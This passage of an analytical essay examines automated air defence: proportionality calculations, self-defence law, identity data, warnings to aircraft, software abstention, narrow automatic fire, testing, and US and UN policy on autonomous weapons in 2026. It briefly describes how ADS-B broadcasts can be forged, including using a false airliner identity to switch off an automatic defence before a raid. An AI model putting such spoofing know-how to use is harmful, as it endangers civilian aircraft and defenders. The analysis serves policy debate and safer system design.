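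The military advantage is harder to assess. Air defence is a comparatively easy case when the advantage is lives saved, because harm and advantage are then measured in the same unit. But suppose the drone is heading for an unstaffed radar instead of the fuel depot. Firing over the town would cause about 0.3 expected deaths and reduce the chance of losing the radar from 20% to 2%. The expected harm and advantage are equal if the radar is worth about 1.7 civilian lives.

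No sensor can measure the radar's value, because it depends on what the army plans to do with it. Losing the radar could lead to hundreds of deaths if it will guide the defence of a city that night, but hardly matters if the army plans to scrap it the next day. The interceptor's value also depends on future plans. Ogirenko and Smilianets report that Patriot interceptors are Ukraine's only weapon against ballistic missiles. Using one on a drone could therefore leave a city unprotected later.

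As with the firing threshold, people could set the values in advance and leave the arithmetic to a program. They would need to assign a value to each protected site and decide how much expected harm counts as excessive. Writing these decisions down would let others question them, but someone would have to update the values whenever plans changed.

Defenders of automation can reply that commanders' estimates are rough and vary. A captain with 15 seconds to decide does not know exactly what a radar is worth either, and another captain might value it differently. If both valuations are lawful, it seems unreasonable to reject a program whose valuation falls between them.

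This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to find the one correct number, but a weaker argument for letting the program set the values, because commanders can disagree for good reasons. One may know that a supply convoy due at dawn depends on the radar. A program trained on the average of past decisions would miss that. Other disagreements come from fear, fatigue or carelessness, and software could remove those. Researchers could separate the two kinds of disagreement by giving many commanders the same engagement and the same plans, then measuring how much their answers still differ.

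### A state's right of self-defence

Proportionality can also refer to a state's whole response to an armed attack. Roscini, a professor of international law, writes about proportionality in this sense, so his conclusions do not automatically apply to a crew deciding whether to fire one missile.

| | Proportionality in attack | Proportionality in self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One attack in an armed conflict | A state's defensive response as a whole |
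| Harm that counts | Harm to civilians and their property | Also harm to soldiers, other states and the environment |
| What the harm is compared with | The military advantage anticipated from that attack | The purpose of stopping the armed attack |

Most scholars, including Roscini, hold the view given in the last entry of the self-defence column. Others compare the size of the response with that of the original attack. Roscini rejects this approach because it could deprive a state of the only effective way to defend itself.

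The two tests can give different results. In April 1988, less than three months before the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf without killing anyone. US forces responded by attacking Iranian oil platforms and destroying two frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that it had to consider the scale of the whole operation, and that the operation was not proportionate. An individual strike in such an operation could still satisfy the rule on proportionality in attack if it caused little civilian harm.

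A state acting in self-defence must also show that force was necessary, meaning that it had no reasonable alternative. It does not have to try negotiations or sanctions first if it can reasonably expect them to fail.

Roscini accepts that AI may help detect an incoming attack, but argues that necessity and proportionality would be very difficult to translate into computer code. Whether an alternative was "reasonable" depends on the context, unlike a speed limit, which is a number, and judging proportionality means balancing different kinds of values. AI would also have few examples to learn from, because states have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945 and the circumstances varied greatly.

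Parts of this argument are weak. He cites a 2019 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross to support the claim that AI systems cannot understand concepts or reason abstractly. The paper predates today's language models, which can discuss what makes an alternative reasonable and nearly match professional forecasters on new questions. He also quotes a warning about turning legal concepts into "discrete, binary decision trees", but a program can use probabilities and weights instead, as in the drone example.

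His point about balancing values applies to any software, because however well a model reasons, someone must decide how much destruction is acceptable to stop an attack. It applies equally to a single missile, since no fixed number defines "excessive" there either. The shortage of examples matters less here, because engineers can test interceptors and study falling wreckage many times.

Roscini also argues that even if the translation succeeded, AI would bring as many problems as advantages. It could make decisions faster and less emotional, but it could also report an attack that was not happening, or encourage a state to treat a forecast as a certainty and strike too early. He recalls a Soviet submarine officer who, in 1962, refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges exploded nearby. It is fair to doubt that software would have refused. But this one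 case does not show how often people judge wisely, and they also make serious mistakes, as the captain of Gettysburg did when he fired on his own side's jets.

AI may also raise the legal standard for those who use it. A state must judge necessity and proportionality using all the information reasonably available, and Roscini expects AI to make more information available. The same reasoning could apply to a single shot. If a battery's software can show every airliner within range of its missile, a commander who fires without checking it will find it hard to argue that hitting one was unexpected.

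## Ways to get better evidence and to limit when a system may fire

Four remedies are fairly simple because they do not require software to judge anyone's intent. They are displaying every airliner within a missile's reach, improving identity data, questioning aircraft directly and strictly limiting automatic fire. Each would have prevented some of the shootdowns, but not all.

### Better identity data

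Encrypted IFF is the most direct protection against friendly fire, because only a transponder loaded with the current key can give a valid reply. Mode 5, the current NATO standard, also has a last-chance query that a friendly aircraft answers even if its crew has put the transponder on standby. Neither helps if the transponder's power supply has failed, as it probably had on the Tornado, or if a display shows old replies, as on Gettysburg. Airliners carry no military IFF, so air-defence crews need other data to recognise them.

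The main source is ADS-B. An aircraft works out its position from navigation satellites and broadcasts it about twice a second on a frequency that anyone can receive. The broadcast may be missing for harmless reasons. Many light aircraft lack the equipment, it can break, and military crews often switch it off. Jamming the satellite signals can also leave an airliner with no position to send, and imitating them can make it broadcast a false position even when the crew is honest. The standard has no encryption or signature, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can also broadcast the position of an aircraft that does not exist.

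Defenders can detect many false positions broadcast by aircraft. Four ground receivers can time the arrival of the same broadcast and calculate where it came from. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an error of several kilometres is easy to detect. A lone ship can compare the broadcast position with its own radar. But these checks do not expose an aircraft that reports its true position under another aircraft's identity. For that, the defender needs the flight plan or confirmation from a controller who has spoken to the crew.

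Sharing such data shrinks the group of aircraft that nobody can account for. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless aircraft for each attacker, and no attacker passes as harmless:

| Harmless aircraft identified | Harmless aircraft left unidentified per attacker | Probability that an unidentified aircraft is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 91% |

With the 80% threshold from the warship example, a crew would hold fire on an unidentified aircraft in the first two rows and shoot in the third. As a side effect, a pilot whose transponder has failed may be in more danger where identity data are excellent than where they are mediocre, although far fewer pilots are unidentified when the data are excellent. More sensors can help if they fail for different reasons. For example, a long-range camera can recognise an airliner whose transponder is dead, though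 not through cloud.

The evidence for this remedy is good, because the correct identity was available somewhere in the force when flight 752 and the Super Hornet were shot down. The remedy would not have saved the Libyan airliner in 1973, since the Israeli pilots knew what it was. A ship's crew also could not use it to determine whether a correctly identified foreign fighter has come to observe or to attack.

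### Asking the aircraft

A crew can learn more by challenging an aircraft than by only watching it, because a challenge can give harmless and hostile pilots reasons to behave differently. If a ship asks an approaching aircraft to turn away, an airline pilot who complies loses a few minutes, while an attacker who complies loses a good position or the whole attack. A spoken answer is weaker evidence, because an attacker can claim to be a cargo flight and still continue the attack.

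How much a response reveals depends on how many harmless crews would hear the request, understand it and comply. Suppose that 5% of attackers would turn away, perhaps to try again later:

| Harmless crews that would turn | Likelihood ratio if the aircraft turns | Likelihood ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 6 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 1 in 16 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 1 in 20 | 95 |

An aircraft's turn after a warning is useful evidence in every row of the table. Failing to turn is strong evidence that the aircraft is hostile only if nearly every harmless crew would have complied. The warnings to Iran Air 655 fell far short of that standard because they didn't clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for. A ship can do better by including the aircraft's transponder code in the warning or by passing the message through the controllers already talking to the crew. Software could prepare both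 messages within seconds and record whether anyone delivered them.

Some pilots will hear the request and have good reason to refuse. In international airspace, a foreign patrol aircraft has a right to fly past a warship, and its crew may want to assert that right. Turning can also be dangerous, as the crew of the British Airways flight near Dubai found in 1988.

A fighter pilot can fly close enough to signal to an aircraft and inspect it. Under ICAO's standard signals, the fighter pilot rocks the wings, flashes the lights and begins a gentle turn to mean "follow me", and the other pilot rocks the wings in reply and follows. An abrupt climbing turn away means that the aircraft may proceed. The fighter pilot can also see markings, weapons or, as with Helios 522, a pilot slumped in a seat. But the Libyan crew saw the Israeli signals and still misunderstood the situation. Time is also limited.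 If an airliner is 20 minutes away and a fighter needs ten to get airborne, ten minutes are left to reach the airliner and inspect it.

Missiles and small drones have no pilot aboard to question. American rules require most drones to broadcast an identity and the operator's location, so police can sometimes question the operator instead. An attacker would leave the broadcast off, but a careless hobbyist would too, so a missing broadcast does not prove hostile intent.

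### Refusing doubtful cases

While a crew waits for a reply, its software can abstain, which means reporting that the evidence does not yet support a decision. In this invented example, a program gives each of 1,000 tracks a probability of attack:

| Probability given | Attackers | Harmless aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 70 | 4 |
| 50% to 90% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% to 50% | 8 | 32 |
| Below 10% | 2 | 854 |

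If the program has to label every track and calls a track hostile when the probability is above 50%, it makes 24 errors, of which 14 are false alarms and 10 are missed attacks. If it leaves the 70 tracks in the middle two rows (7% of the total) unlabelled, its errors fall by three quarters, to six.

But those 70 tracks include 28 attackers, and for some of them time will run out before better evidence arrives. Holding fire on all 70 at that point would result in 4 false alarms and 30 missed attacks, while firing on all 70 would result in 46 false alarms and 2 missed attacks. With 200 people on each harmless aircraft and 300 deaths from each missed attack, either rule leads to 9,800 deaths, compared with 5,800 if the crew goes back to the program's best guess for each track. At the deadline, a crew with trustworthy probabilities should therefore compare each track's probability with the firing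 threshold instead of treating all doubtful tracks alike.

The probabilities may not be trustworthy. Bhutia and colleagues describe the pignistic transformation, a standard way to turn an undecided answer back into probabilities by dividing the belief in a group equally among its members. In the earlier example, the two classifiers disagreed, and their combined answer was 0.31 for bomber, 0.31 for airliner and 0.38 for "either". Dividing the 0.38 equally gives each a probability of 50%. But if there are 1,000 airliners for each bomber, evidence that fits both equally well should leave the probability of a bomber at about 0.1%. The equal split is a convention, so a crew that fired because of it would be acting without evidence.

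The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) has a rule that resembles abstention. A system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Engineers could make a minimum probability one of those limits. Asking an operator requires a working link and someone with time to answer.

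Abstaining when the answer is close also does not prevent confident mistakes, such as those about the Tornado and the jets returning to the Truman. To avoid these, a program would have to abstain whenever its inputs are suspect too, for instance when the IFF has failed its last check.

### Automatic fire within narrow limits

Another approach is to allow automatic fire only where intent is hardly in doubt. CNAS describes an early example, CAPTOR, an American mine introduced in 1979. It was moored by a cable in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. The risk of a mistake was very low because no civilians travel at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

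The Pentagon rejected LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that lacked those protections. It could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in longer searches over larger areas. A data link to an operator would have reduced the risk, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

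In air defence, the case for automatic fire depends heavily on the type of object:

| Object | Harmless things that resemble it | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Very few, such as a test missile or a falling rocket stage | Whether it will hit anything worth an interceptor |
| Cruise missile | A friendly jet flying low and fast | Whether all friendly jets are accounted for |
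| Slow attack drone | A light aircraft, a helicopter or a friendly drone | Whether anyone is aboard and who owns it |
| Crewed aircraft | Other crewed aircraft, including the same type on a harmless flight | What the pilot means to do |

A ballistic missile falling at a kilometre a second is four times as fast as an airliner and follows a path that no airliner can fly. Even so, engineers need to define the permitted type of target narrowly. A Patriot battery limited to ballistic missiles would not have fired at the Tornado, but one that could also fire automatically at anti-radiation missiles might have.

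The risk of mistaking a harmless aircraft for a slow drone depends on what else is flying nearby. A Shahed flies at about the speed of a light aircraft, but Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, which removed most of the harmless aircraft that software could confuse with one. Friendly aircraft are still at risk, because Ukrainian crews hunt drones from light propeller aircraft. A program with an excellent record over Kharkiv could be dangerous near a flying club in Poland, where an aircraft at the same speed and height is usually flown by a private pilot.

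*DoDD 3000.09* already makes defensive use easier to approve. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if they fire at "materiel" (roughly, equipment rather than people) to defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against urgent or massed attacks. The exemption has no separate condition for aircraft with people aboard or for defences close to a civil airway. Exempt systems still need testing and a legal review, but they skip the senior officials' check that a design accounts for risks to "non-targets".

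### When civil traffic enters the zone

A zone that is empty when a commander switches on automatic fire may not stay empty. If a civil aircraft strays into a closed zone once every ten days on average, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.4% in an hour and 95% in a month. Permission that expires after an hour is therefore far safer than permission that lasts until someone cancels it.

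The area being watched must also be larger than the area in which the weapon may engage. If an interceptor can fly 100 kilometres in two minutes, an airliner 130 kilometres away at launch could come within its reach, because the airliner covers 30 kilometres in that time.

The simplest safeguard is to return the system to manual control whenever civil traffic comes within this larger area. However, an attacker could use one cheap transmitter to broadcast a false airliner identity and switch off the automatic defence just before a raid. A better design would check the broadcast against radar and block only shots that could reach the airliner, while continuing to engage missiles elsewhere. When a missile and a real airliner are close together, no such rule avoids the choice between stopping the missile and protecting the airliner, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the system should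 do.

### What tests could show

Developers can learn a lot about a system by connecting it to live radar with its launchers disabled, letting it run for months and listing every aircraft it would have shot at. Each false alarm would involve a real flight that they could investigate.

The acceptable error rate depends on how many flights a system monitors. About 160 airliners crossed eastern Ukraine on the day MH17 was shot down. At that rate, a system that wrongly chose to fire at one airliner in 10,000 would do so nearly six times a year. Limiting this to one error in a century would require an error rate of one in 5.8 million, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 17.5 million flights without an error. Collecting that many from local traffic would take 300 years. Airlines worldwide make roughly 100,000 flights a day, so six months of recorded broadcasts would be enough,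 but those records come mainly from aircraft with working equipment. They would therefore test how the software treats ordinary flights but give very little evidence of how it treats one with a dead transponder.

Testers have to create the rare cases themselves. The table in the first section lists seven sources of evidence. If each source can be working, silent or wrong, there are 2,187 combinations, and a computer can replay the same thousand flights under all of them. Such a trial would show which faults the software detects, which make it abstain and which make it fire, but it would not test faults that nobody had listed.

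Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system trained on many environments may still perform badly in the tropics or East Asia if its developers test it only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning makes this worse because each adjustment fits the software more closely to the test location.

On paper, US requirements are demanding. *DoDD 3000.09* calls for realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", new tests when the software changes, and monitoring for changes in the surroundings. It directs developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", without giving a figure, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

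Practice is less consistent, and a written requirement to monitor a system does not guarantee monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four described requirements that were not in line with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey cannot show how common these gaps are, because the department has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage.

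### US rules in late 2026

*DoDD 3000.09*, dated January 2023, allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. That would be a strict standard for air defence, because a drone detector would have to maintain its performance even when it suddenly faced civil traffic.

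The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report from that month, still describes the 2023 text.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, objected to the timetable. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then withdraw access to their bases or airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to trick a hastily built system into causing such an incident. This concern is plausible for air defence, where forging an identity can be easy, but how far it applies depends on what the revision changes.

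The Pentagon is already trying to field counter-drone weapons faster. Under a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, officials must weigh the risk of delaying a system alongside the risk of using it. They may grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Weighing delay is reasonable, because people can die if drones get through. The limit on repeat reviews is more doubtful when a system that passed its review at a desert base moves to one beside an airport. Whether officials treat the new surroundings as a material change will matter more than the memorandum's wording. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational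 use.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes systems in which AI initiates actions while a person monitors them. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode does both, so the official's statement can be true only if "AI" excludes older systems with fixed rules.

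The definitions matter because a program that only labels a track can lead to a shot. *DoDD 3000.09* treats a system as semi-autonomous if software identifies and ranks the targets but an operator selects them, and such systems need no senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The Patriot case supports a broad reading of that idea, because a person approved the shot at the Tornado after the software had mislabelled the aircraft.

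### The UN talks and the Red Cross

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. None of the treaty's protocols deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them.

By the autumn of 2026 a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible text. American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards before that agreement, according to Fakti. The removed passages would have required systems to be "predictable" and "reliable" and a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike.

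The treaty's members met in Geneva that November and agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, leaving open whether it will be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them, and that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

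The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate rules on these weapons and pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a General Assembly committee the month before. Since 2021 it has proposed restricting the weapons it would not prohibit by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians, with a person able to intervene.

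### Prohibition or performance standards

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on others. One argument is that the person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. The UN human rights office adds that machines may not be able to make the complex assessments the law requires, and that armed groups and criminals could obtain these weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

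This case is stronger because existing tests are weak. A performance standard protects airline passengers only if someone can measure the performance, and nobody has yet measured how well software recognises the intent of real attackers. A ban does not depend on that measurement. But it is hard to enforce, because the same launcher can run in manual or automatic mode and an inspector cannot tell which from the outside. A ban on all automatic fire would also leave ships very little time to stop a missile, though the campaigners' proposal does not go that far.

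People who favour performance standards point to human error. CNAS cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those mistakes. If software misidentifies fewer aircraft than crews do, forbidding it would lead to more deaths. CNAS also suggests that better data processing might have prevented the Vincennes disaster. That is plausible if the program had contradicted the false reports that the aircraft was descending. But the Afghan figures come mainly from a war on the ground, and there is no comparison of crews and software on the same air tracks to settle the matter.

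Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want binding rules, but based on how a system behaves rather than on labels such as "human in the loop". They would apply extra oversight when a weapon depends on modern AI methods that bring specific risks, such as failure in unfamiliar places, and those methods help to decide or advise on the use of force. This would cover a program that only recommends a shot, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons could miss. It would not have covered the Patriot software that misidentified the Tornado in 2003, because people wrote that system's criteria for identifying missiles.

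Either approach needs a clear rule for crewed aircraft. A missile aimed at a bomber will probably also kill the people inside. If a treaty defines that as targeting people, automatic fire at crewed aircraft would be illegal even in wartime. If it defines the bomber as equipment, the ban would not cover crewed aircraft, the one kind of target whose pilot might still turn back.
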